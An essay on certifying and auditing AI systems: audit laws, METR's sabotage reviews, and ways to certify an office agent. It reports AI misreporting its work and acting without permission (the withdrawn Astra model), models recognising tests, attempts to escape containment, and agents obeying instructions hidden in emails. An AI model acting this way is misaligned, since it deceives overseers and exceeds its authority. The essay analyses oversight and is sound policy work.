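Credit rating agencies had to make a judgement closer to the one an AI certifier makes. A credit rating certifies the quality of a debt, and the top grade, AAA, means that the lender is extremely unlikely to lose money. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks combined thousands of mortgages into securities and paid the agencies to rate them. Scholl writes in the opinion piece *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that when an agency's employee thought a security didn't deserve AAA, the bank went to a more compliant competitor.

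According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

The penalties came late, with the parent company of Standard & Poor's agreeing in 2015 to pay about $1.4 billion over its ratings and Moody's agreeing in 2017 to pay about $860 million. Both agencies are still among the world's largest. Scholl argues that an agency had no commercial reason to behave differently, because being stricter would have immediately reduced its market share, while the penalties were years away and too small to threaten its survival.

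This explanation is convincing but incomplete, because the agencies also had a bad threat model. Their calculations gave little weight to a nationwide fall in house prices, which would make many borrowers default at once. An analyst with no interest in pleasing the bank would have rated many of the same securities AAA using the same model. The two problems probably reinforced each other, since an agency has little reason to look for faults in a model that wins it business.

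An AI certificate usually combines measurements with forecasts. "The agent failed none of 30,000 tasks" is a measurement, like a reading from a chimney. "The agent will rarely leak a contract" is a forecast, like a credit rating. If someone independent chooses and pays the certifier, the measurement should be more trustworthy, but trusting the forecast also requires someone to test the threat model.

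### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has twice reviewed Anthropic's arguments about sabotage by its models. The first review, published in October 2025, covered a pilot report in which Anthropic concluded that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not completely negligible. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but not with every argument for it. In March 2026 it published a review of the corresponding report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed about the level of risk but wanted better evidence on some points, including how much the model's ability to recognise tests might weaken the results.

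METR saw material that Anthropic had removed from the public version and could ask the company questions. DeepMind's reviewers had to work mostly from a published paper. With closer access, a reviewer can find out whether a vague sentence hides a weak argument or only a trade secret, and can ask for changes before publication.

Even an unredacted report is the developer's account of itself. A reviewer can judge whether the conclusion follows from the tests described, but would need the original logs, and a way to choose which ones to inspect, to confirm that the tests happened as described and that nobody left out an unwelcome one. Similarly, a reviewer who hears that a company's monitors would notice suspicious behaviour learns only what the company believes, and would have to try to get past the monitors to test that belief.

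METR does well on some of the five questions. It says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free use of their models. It published its disagreements, and it judged Anthropic's argument as well as whether the company had followed its own rules. But Anthropic chose METR as the reviewer and controlled its access, and METR had no power to stop a release.

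Unpaid reviewers can also feel pressure to please AI companies, because they lose the work if they lose access. According to CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. A legal right to access would remove this pressure, but giving up fees doesn't.

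### Compliance and adequacy

An auditor can check whether a developer followed its safety framework or whether the framework is good enough. Suppose a framework requires the company to test how much each new model can help with biological weapons, and to delay the release if the score exceeds 80. A *compliance* auditor checks that the company ran the test and acted on the score. Someone who assesses *adequacy* asks why the limit is 80, whether the test measures real danger, and why the framework doesn't cover cyberattacks.

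Compliance audits are useful because they make it harder for a company to publish an impressive framework and then ignore it, and because two competent auditors should usually reach the same result. But a company can get a perfect result by promising little. Only an adequacy assessment can find a missing threat or an incorrect path to harm.

American lawmakers have taken several approaches. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

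| Rule | Status | What the outside auditor checks | Legal benefit to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Compliance with the Act | Avoids penalties |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law, but audits are voluntary | Controls needed to comply with state law | Courts treat the audit as relevant, not conclusive |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Federal bill | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Avoids penalties |
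| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Federal bill | Adequacy of the framework and safeguards | Avoids penalties |
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement | "Model safety", not yet defined | None |

### Illinois

Illinois, California and New York all have laws on the most capable "frontier" models, but only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A large developer must have one every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

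The auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations under the Act and assesses its internal controls for doing so, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the test as whether the developer has "substantially complied". One obligation is to publish and follow a framework covering catastrophic risks, safeguards, cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). So an auditor could object if a framework had no section on assessing catastrophic risk, but would probably pass a developer that faithfully followed a poor one.

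The Act sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and developers must publish the audit results. A developer that breaks the law risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A state agency may also publish a list of compliant developers, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The list could easily give false assurance, because customers will probably take "compliant" to mean "safe".

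### California

California has begun by regulating the auditors, through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. From 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state before conducting certain AI audits. SB 813 creates a higher, optional status, the independent verification organisation, for auditors that demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks. An executive order later in September brought some of this forward. According to Mondaq, the state must publish the criteria for the higher status by 1 May 2027 and open the register that year.

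The text of the law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has several rules that a buyer anywhere could copy into a contract:

- Auditors may not evaluate a system or process that they helped to design, build or run.
- Nobody may audit work for which they had significant responsibility at the same company in the previous 12 months.
- Nobody may negotiate for a job with the company while auditing it.
- The report must describe what the auditor didn't assess, and any important gaps in the evidence or access.

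The last rule is especially valuable because it makes the auditor answer the question about access in writing. But the auditor has to give the report only to the company it audited, and the law doesn't require publication. The legislature also weakened the rule on jobs. An earlier version barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final one lets them start negotiating for a job there as soon as they finish the audit.

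Both laws define the audit as a check on internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. This is narrower than the original plan for SB 813, under which private bodies would certify that models had acceptable safeguards and withdraw the certificate from models that didn't. A later version, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would also have let auditors assess a model against an "advanced safety standard", but the final law dropped that option.

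The legal reward shrank too. The versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how:

1. At first, certification would have been a defence if somebody sued the developer over an injury or property damage.
2. Then it would have created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut.
3. In the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the lawsuit.

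The smaller legal benefit suits an audit that checks only compliance. If such an audit had given developers a full defence, people harmed by a threat missing from the framework could have lost their case because of an audit that didn't cover that threat. Mondaq finds the exact meaning of the final wording unclear but expects that courts may count an audit in a developer's favour. The law also requires the state to disclaim any endorsement of the AI systems themselves.

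On 18 November 2026 four experts appointed by Newsom went much further, recommending that the state require independent testing, license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lack independence or expertise. CalMatters reports that they also asked the state to consider assigning auditors to companies. That would be close to the Gujarat reform, and it would address Saurous's soft pressure more directly than any conflict-of-interest rule.

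Their proposed surcharge on the fees that companies pay to auditors, which would fund a public computing service, could work against this idea. It would make every extra hour of auditing more expensive, so companies would have a reason to buy as little as the law allows. The state would need to set the amount of work as well as choose the auditor. These are only recommendations, and the legislature would have to turn most of them into law.

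### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act, or H.R. 9925, would require both kinds of audit. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that members of both parties introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 and that it went to two committees. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own framework. "Large" means revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also have to retain a federally licensed verifier to assess whether its framework, governance and safeguards are adequate.

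The verifier would be able to see unredacted records and question staff, and would have to disclose any important limit on its access in its report. It would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't suppress a bad result. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to report that within seven days. It couldn't stop a release itself, but if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

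The bill doesn't leave the verifier completely free to judge the threat model, because it defines catastrophic risk itself. The harm must come from a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

- helped somebody to develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
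- carried out a cyberattack or something like murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

This definition is itself a threat model, and it covers accidents poorly. In one of the paths that DeepMind's reviewers drew up, a coding assistant makes a settings change that cuts off hospitals. That path seems to fall outside the definition, no matter how many patients die, because nobody attacked anything, a person approved the step, and the model never escaped control. A verifier could meet all the bill's requirements and still leave this path out.

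The bill's standard of adequacy is also fairly easy to meet. Safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. For example, a model with a 10 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of damage has an expected loss of $100 million. Any developer that needs a licensed verifier has had revenue of more than $5 billion over three years, so it could easily argue that the benefits are greater. Most people would still be alarmed by a 1 in 10 chance of a catastrophe. The comparison is harder to make for deaths, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the probabilities.

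#### What a verifier would lose by being wrong

Developers would choose and pay the verifiers. The bill bans payments that depend on the result of the compliance audit and requires the Commerce Department to write conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers. Banning such payments leaves the main problem in place, because an auditor that receives the same fee whatever it reports still hopes for next year's contract.

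Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by the models they assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by their wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. They would have this protection because a small organisation couldn't survive a claim for $1 billion, and competent ones might otherwise refuse the work. But it also means that a careless verifier would mainly risk losing its licence.

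The government would have to revoke that licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy, and that the developer hadn't acted. The exception is fair, but it also encourages the verifier to recommend a remedy for every weakness it can think of, which makes the important recommendations hard to find among dozens of trivial ones. A buyer reading such a report should look for the recommendations that the developer declined to follow.

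The government could also order extra assessments at any time, including some to reproduce a verifier's findings. This is the part of the bill that most resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat. It would work best if officials randomly chose some findings to recheck instead of waiting for a scandal.

Judging by the sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a good report would not protect developers from lawsuits. The summary also says the bill would stop states from imposing their own audit duties on frontier developers, and it lists Illinois SB 315 among the bill's targets. For developers just below the very large tier, the bill's compliance audit would then replace the state's.

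### The White House accord

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. They agreed to internal controls, external audits and board supervision. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the government was considering making the accord binding.

Officials and the companies met again on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement, in which the companies agree to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026". By the end of January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance.

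The auditors may therefore start a month before the companies finish writing the standards. They could use that time to help make the standards stricter, but an auditor who helps write a standard can no longer judge it as an outsider. The statement's phrase "model safety" could cover anything from a full review of a company's threat model to a look at its monitoring software. Each company picks its own auditor, and breaking the agreement carries no legal penalty. A buyer who sees "audited under the White House accord" on a website should ask for the auditor's written instructions.

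### The dispute over private verifiers

The idea behind these licensed verifiers predates the bills. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a version in 2023, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, has argued for another. Government would set the outcomes AI systems must achieve, such as an acceptable level of risk, and license private organisations to check whether developers achieve them. The verifiers would compete to find better ways of measuring safety, and any that failed could lose their licence.

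The appeal of private verification is clearest for AI because models change within months, while a legislature can take years to amend a technical rule. A private verifier can also pay salaries that a government department usually can't. According to Scholl, Freedman also hopes to "insulate the facts" about a system from political decisions about how to respond to them.

The people who developed this idea have also helped turn it into policy. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the bill, and in November a panel that included Hadfield recommended licensing auditors. This doesn't make them wrong, but the bill and the panel's report shouldn't count as two independent endorsements.

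Scholl thinks the market would favor lenient verifiers. A verifier that found more problems than the law required would be slower and more expensive than its competitors, so developers would go elsewhere, as banks did when choosing credit rating agencies. He also doubts that customers would demand stricter verifiers. People who buy a building want strict fire rules because a fire might hurt them, but someone who buys an AI system may see a lenient verifier as a sign that the product has fewer restrictions.

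How much customers care about strict checks depends on who would be hurt. The office agent's buyer has a strong reason to want a strict check for leaked contracts, since the contracts are its own. It has much less reason to pay for a check on whether the underlying model could help somebody attack a hospital. Competition between verifiers could therefore work reasonably well for harms to the customer but badly for harms to strangers, which are what most of the American rules cover.

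Freedman and Hadfield's supporters could reply that the government should assign the verifiers, as California's panel suggests. Scholl argues that verifiers who got their work by lottery would have no reason to compete, so the scheme would lose the innovation that was supposed to justify it. That seems too pessimistic. The second year of the Gujarat trial combined random assignment with rewards for accuracy. A government could likewise assign more work, or pay more, to verifiers whose earlier findings were confirmed when someone repeated their work, so that they competed to impress the government instead of their clients.

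This reply depends on having something to check the verifiers against. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney, but nobody can measure whether a model would have helped with an attack that never took place. A government could instead plant a flaw in a model and record which verifiers found it, as researchers did in the hidden-objective competition. Such tests would quickly reveal a lazy or incompetent verifier, but they would be less useful for judging whether verifiers can find flaws that the government's own researchers hadn't thought to plant.

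Scholl also denies that anyone can insulate facts from politics, and notes that proof that vaccines are safe hasn't kept them out of political fights. He is probably right, but a government laboratory couldn't insulate facts from politics either, so this isn't a reason to prefer one. Public inspectors can also share the industry's mistakes. The FAA had no clients to lose, yet its own guidance was the source of the false assumption about how pilots would respond on the 737 MAX.

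*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) accepts that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in different expertise. But it warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to, and that there is little agreement on which AI risks matter most or how they would arise. This more basic difficulty affects every assessor, public or private. It is a particular problem for the licensing idea, which begins with the government setting an outcome that others can measure. If nobody can measure that outcome, the government can't tell a good verifier from a bad one, and verifiers compete only on price and speed.

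Supporters can answer that measurement will improve only if somebody pays people to work on it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, makes a similar argument. It describes California's earlier frontier AI law, SB 53, as a way to produce the evidence that later rules will need, and recommends that the state strengthen its system for evaluating models. That is a good argument for starting audits now, but developers should not get a legal defence for passing them until the audits can detect what they are meant to detect.

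Buyers can borrow from Gujarat without waiting for any of these laws. If 20 firms use the office agent, they could choose an issuer together and have the seller pay it a fixed fee through them, instead of each questioning an issuer that the seller selected. They could also keep a tenth of the budget for a second team to repeat some of the tests without telling the issuer which ones. The contract should let the issuer send its full report to all 20 firms, even if it refuses to certify the agent. If the seller won't agree to that, the buyers have some reason to doubt the existing certificate too.

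## What to certify when the threat model cannot be validated

Suppose an issuer works for the buyer, sees all of the seller's records and may publish what it likes. After two months it reports that the office agent's test results are sound, but that it can't tell whether the threat model is. The buyer wants an answer by Friday, but nobody has used such agents long enough to know how outsiders will attack them.

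The issuer has six options, and it can combine most of them.

| Option | What the issuer would tell the buyer |
|---|---|
| Refuse | "We can't certify this agent, for these reasons." |
| Certify a narrower use | "It is safe enough for internal email." |
| Compare | "It leaks no more than the assistants it replaces." |
| Assume the worst | "We assume that outsiders can control it, and these protections allow for that." |
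| Rely on guards | "It can't send anything to an address outside your list." |
| Set an expiry date | "This holds for three weeks." |

### Refusing

Refusing to issue a certificate avoids false assurance and gives the seller a reason to pay for the missing work. But the seller may find a more compliant issuer, or the buyer may go ahead without a certificate and without knowing why it was refused. An issuer that refuses should therefore publish its reasons and say what evidence would change its decision.

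OpenAI made a similar decision about one of its own models in September 2026, when it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's reasons were that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. That decision was easier than the issuer's because the tests had found bad behaviour. An issuer with clean tests and an unvalidated threat model has no such finding to cite, and the seller will complain that it is refusing on a hunch.

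Refusing to certify is still the right answer when a mistake would be irreversible, it would hurt people who never agreed to the risk, and no other safeguard would catch it. An AI system that sets drug doses without supervision meets all three conditions. A firm can usually survive a leaked contract, so the other options are worth trying for the office agent.

### Certifying a narrower use

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes claims that hold only within a stated context, such as one kind of data, one group of users or one type of task. An issuer could certify the office agent for internal email only, and this seems to deal with the threat from hostile outsiders.

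Narrowing the use also lowers the upper bound on the failure rate that the same amount of testing can support. If the testers spread 30,000 clean tasks evenly over ten kinds of work, they have 3,000 of each, and the upper bound for any one kind is 1 in 1,000. With two kinds of work, it is 1 in 5,000.

An employee may still forward a colleague a stranger's email that contains a hidden instruction. The narrower use has its own paths to harm, so it needs a new hazard analysis. Software should also enforce the limit, because busy staff are likely to break a written rule against connecting the agent to the public inbox.

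The seller may dislike a certificate limited to internal email, since many customers want an agent to answer strangers. It may then advertise the certification prominently on its website and put the limit in small print.

### No worse than what it replaces

A buyer who can't determine how safe the agent is may still be able to tell whether it is safer than the people who do the job now. Lee and colleagues list "marginal risk without ground truth" as one of four recurring patterns in AI safety cases. In this pattern, the issuer compares the system with an existing one rather than with an absolute limit. This helps when nobody knows the right answer, such as which of five bids deserved a contract.

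The statistics can be simple. Say the firm's assistants sent 4 confidential documents to the wrong people in 20,000 tasks, and the agent sent none in 30,000 similar ones. If both had the same failure rate, each of the four mistakes would have had a 40 per cent chance of falling among the assistants' tasks. The chance that all four did is

$$\left(\frac{20{,}000}{50{,}000}\right)^4 = 0.4^4 \approx 0.026$$

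or less than 3 per cent. The agent therefore probably makes this kind of mistake less often than the assistants did.

An AI system may make kinds of mistakes that people never would. A human assistant who finds "forward the latest contracts" in a stranger's invoice query will probably ask somebody about it, whereas a thousand copies of an AI agent may all follow the instruction. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) reject human performance as a measure of acceptable risk in defence. They argue that AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, so it should be held to the risk limits for technological systems even if it does a person's job.

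Total harm can also rise when the failure rate falls. If the agent fails half as often per task as the assistants but does four times as many tasks, the firm will have twice as many leaks. Lee and colleagues also point out that the people or systems used for comparison were often never formally certified, so an agent that is "no worse" than they are may still be bad.

A subtler problem appears when the seller compares each version with the one before. Such tests normally allow a small margin, because nobody can show that two rates are exactly equal. If every version may be 10 per cent worse than the last, the tenth update can be

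$$1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$$

times as bad as the original. Medical researchers call this "biocreep". The cure is to keep comparing new versions with the original baseline.

Comparing the new system with the old one gives good evidence about harms that the old system also caused. The issuer should list separately, alongside the comparison, the harms that only the new system can cause, and should not let a good result in the comparison make up for gaps in that list.

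### Assuming the worst

An issuer or developer can also assume that a system has a dangerous ability and apply safeguards accordingly, without first settling whether it does. OpenAI rates a model's ability "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. In July 2025 the company treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

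OpenAI did the same at the higher level a year later. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 the company decided its unreleased Astra model might have Critical hacking abilities. It applied its strictest controls to Astra and extended monitoring to all of the model's work with tools. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, so the precaution had put the protections in place more than three weeks before the confirmation.

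The approach is sensible because a developer who acts on a wrong assumption wastes some money and time, while one who waits for proof may get it in the form of an attack. But the waste can be considerable. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers, and many Astra workloads had to stop until engineers moved them to safer systems.

Assuming the worst settles only one part of the threat model, which is whether the system is capable of a particular harm. Someone still has to decide which harms to assume. A model that its developer treats as dangerous in hacking may have no special protection against helping with fraud. A developer that has already assumed the worst may also see less reason to measure what the model can do. The protections need testing too, so a buyer who reads "treated as High" should ask which protections the developer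 added as a result and who has tried to get past them.

### Guards that work whatever the cause

When an aircraft has a feature that existing rules don't cover, the FAA writes "special conditions", extra requirements for that feature. In 2007 it wrote some for the Boeing 787's large lithium-ion batteries. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, and its tests suggested that a fault in one cell wouldn't spread to the next. In January 2013, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, two batteries failed within ten days. The fault had spread from cell to cell, and the FAA grounded the aircraft.

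Three months later the FAA approved a redesign, although nobody had established what started the failures. Boeing had changed the battery and its charger in several ways and put the battery in a steel box vented outside the aircraft. The protection the box provides doesn't depend on knowing the cause. When a cell overheated in a parked 787 in Tokyo the following January, the damage stayed inside the box.

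Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the same approach for AI. They want several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure can cause an accident. They also want engineers to divide the system into separate parts, monitor the AI from outside and make the whole system fail safely. They don't think training or careful prompts can replace these measures. For the office agent, this might mean:

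- ordinary software that blocks any message to an address outside an approved list
- a ten-minute delay before outgoing mail leaves, with a button to stop it
- one agent that reads outside email but can't open contracts, and another that opens contracts but never sees outside email.

The approved list is also easy to test, because an engineer can read the blocking code and try thousands of forbidden addresses.

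Guards still rest on the assumption that the harm has to pass through the place they protect. Someone could paste a price into a message to an approved address, or the agent could delete the contract instead of leaking it. An issuer should therefore write down the assumption behind each guard and look for cases where the harm bypassed the guard.

Some tasks are also hard to check without more AI. Simple code can compare an address with a list, but it can't determine whether a contract summary reveals too much. Bloomfield and Rushby accept AI checkers if they differ from the system they check and are demonstrably more reliable. An issuer that can't demonstrate this should not count the checker as a separate layer.

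OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the attack on Hugging Face. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company no longer relies on isolation alone. OpenAI trains its most capable models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. This is a demanding test of the barriers, but it reveals only the escape routes that the models find and report.

### Provisional approval in other fields

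An issuer can also approve a system for a short time and demand better evidence before renewing. Other fields have long done this, sometimes with bad results.

In the United States, an aircraft that hasn't met the normal standards can fly with an experimental certificate. Its early flights must stay inside an assigned test area, the owner can't carry paying passengers, and the word "experimental" has to appear near the cabin door. Many of these aircraft are home-built. The NTSB found in 2012 that home-built aircraft made up about 10 per cent of the country's non-airline fleet but had 21 per cent of its fatal accidents in 2011. Their pilots and flights differ from others, so the certificate doesn't account for the whole gap. The certificate limits how many people a failure can hurt and warns those who climb in, but it was never meant to make these aircraft as safe as the rest.

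Another of the study's findings is relevant to AI. Fourteen of the 224 accidents happened on a new owner's first flight in a second-hand aircraft. The aircraft had flown before, but its new pilot didn't know how it handled.

Medicines regulators approve some drugs early if patients have few alternatives. The European Union's conditional authorisation lasts one year at a time, and the maker must agree to supply further data. The European Medicines Agency reviewed the first ten years of the scheme, in which 30 medicines had received one:

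| Outcome by 2016 | Medicines |
|---|---|
| Full authorisation, after four years on average | 11 |
| Still conditional | 17 |
| Withdrawn by the maker for commercial reasons | 2 |
| Revoked for safety or lack of benefit | 0 |

The table could mean that the agency chose well, or that regulators find it hard to withdraw a medicine that patients already use.

The American record partly supports the second reading. Under "accelerated approval", the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can accept an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, if the company later runs a trial to confirm it. In 2022 government inspectors found that 104 of 278 such approvals still had incomplete trials, 35 of them past their planned completion date. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, this way. A large trial published in 2019 found no benefit, but the drug kept its approval until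 2023.

Congress responded in 2022 by letting the FDA require that the confirming trial be under way before approval, and by making withdrawal quicker. An issuer of AI certificates could adopt both ideas. The seller of the office agent should have hired the hostile-email testers before the certificate starts, and the certificate should end automatically unless the issuer renews it. Revoking it would be harder, because by then the seller will have customers and a sales target to protect, and lawyers to contest the decision.

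### Setting the expiry date

Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which puts the chance of $t$ more clean tasks after $t_0$ clean ones at $t_0/(t_0+t)$, gives a starting point. An issuer who wants that chance to be at least $c$ can therefore certify at most

$$t = t_0\,\frac{1-c}{c}$$

tasks. With 30,000 clean tests and $c = 0.9$, this is 3,333 tasks, which the buyer's firm would get through in less than two days. If an even chance is acceptable, the certificate can last 30,000 tasks, or three working weeks.

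Each task the system completes in the office without a failure adds to the record. After three weeks without a failure, the record holds 60,000 clean tasks, so the next certificate can last six weeks at the same confidence, and the one after that twelve. A seller therefore needs a longer clean record to get a longer certificate.

These figures hold only if somebody would notice a failure and the threats stay the same. The issuer should therefore also limit the certificate's term to a few months at most, and end it earlier if the missing evidence is due sooner. The term has to be short enough to matter, but an issuer that needs a month for each renewal can't offer three-week certificates to hundreds of firms. It would have to automate much of the checking or accept fewer customers.

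### Withdrawal triggers

Some events should end or suspend a certificate before its date.

| Event | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The seller replaces the language model | The certificate ends |
| New tools | The agent gains access to payroll | Switch off the tool until the issuer has assessed it |
| New users | A second department starts using the agent | Supervise them, and review within a week |
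| Broken assumption | The approved list has grown from 40 addresses to 4,000 | Suspend until somebody corrects it |
| Incident outside the threat list | The agent obeys an instruction in a supplier's price list | Suspend at once |

The last row deserves the fastest response. If the threat model covers the kind of mistake the agent made, the issuer can add it to the count and recalculate the failure rate. But an incident of an unlisted kind, even one where a guard stopped the harm, shows that the list is incomplete and so casts doubt on every figure that came from it.

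The buyer often can't see when the model changes, although it can see when new staff arrive. Lee and colleagues warn that applications depend on language models that outside companies may update without notice. The contract should oblige the seller to announce changes. The buyer can also give the agent the same 200 tasks every morning and compare the answers. This comparison will almost certainly detect an update that changes the agent's behaviour on 5 per cent of tasks, but on any one morning it has only an 18 per cent chance of detecting an update that affects 0.1 per cent.

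InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed a company-wide trigger. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. The level would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's own figures also come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and a trigger is weak if only the company under review can tell when it has been reached.

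### What OpenAI proposes for training runs

Certificates usually concern finished products, but the Hugging Face incident happened during testing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star".

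The journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the guidelines in detail. The document has to cover three technical matters:

1. **Alignment training.** Developers look for faulty tasks that the model could pass by cheating, and track whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test.
2. **Containment.** They keep the model in a sealed environment, attack that environment repeatedly to find gaps, and store records that nobody can alter.
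3. **Monitoring.** If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

Another team member then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to reply. The document goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a flaw that undermines the safety case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company has to start its plan for pausing every affected run.

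The dissent and the pause are the parts best suited to an unvalidated threat model. The dissent means someone is paid to look for missing threats, and the pause means a new discovery can cancel the safety case. A company that certifies office software could adopt both within a week.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI and has reason to want the run to succeed. thezvi thinks the full version would be far better than current practice but would still fall short of a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about "the enumeration pattern", in which developers list the risks they know and deal with each in turn. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard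 stopped it, which would give developers many more chances to learn.

OpenAI reported in November that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before each new stage. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it also signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine claims such as whether training rewarded the model for undermining its developers. Apollo will publish its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that their access falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised.

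### The office agent's new certificate

The issuer of the office agent's certificate can now combine several of the options. In this invented version, the issuer has rerun the tests without assuming that staff cancel their mistakes, and the seller has installed the approved address list.

| Part | Provisional certificate |
|---|---|
| System | Office agent 2.1, with a named version of the language model and access to internal email and documents |
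| Use | Tasks that trained employees request. No outside inbox and no payroll |
| Harm | Sending a confidential document to anyone not entitled to see it |
| Threats covered | Mistaken instructions from authorised users |
| Threats not covered | Instructions hidden in forwarded emails or supplier files, deleted documents, and threats that nobody has listed |
| Evidence | 30,000 test tasks with no failures, which fits any failure rate up to about 1 in 10,000 for the threats covered |
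| Guard | Software blocks outside addresses that aren't on the buyer's list. It doesn't stop leaks to addresses on the list |
| Doubt | Nobody has validated the threat model. Two teams found 26 threats and may have missed between 4 and 24. The issuer sees a 10 per cent chance that the model is badly wrong, and then 1 task in 20 might fail |
| Expiry | After 30,000 tasks or three weeks, whichever comes first |
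| Ends or pauses early | New model, new tools, new users, a broken assumption, or any incident outside the list |
| Still to come | Results of hostile-email tests, which have already begun. No renewal without them |

The seller will want a shorter statement for its website. It could use "Provisional: tested for staff mistakes, not for hostile email", followed by the expiry date. Few sellers would choose that wording, so the issuer should require it of any seller that uses the issuer's name.

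The issuer's figure of 10 per cent is a judgement, but printing it lets the buyer ask for the reasons behind it and record how often things turn out badly when this issuer says "10 per cent".

### Whether to certify at all

Some people argue against writing any of this, because a safety check means comparing something with a standard. A fire door passes because a standard states how many minutes it must hold back a fire. No agreed standard states what a language model must never do or where people must not use it. On this view, a team that finds few faults hasn't shown that the model is "partly safe", and the check is meaningless. Others reply that a door holds back a fire for just as long whether or not a standard exists.

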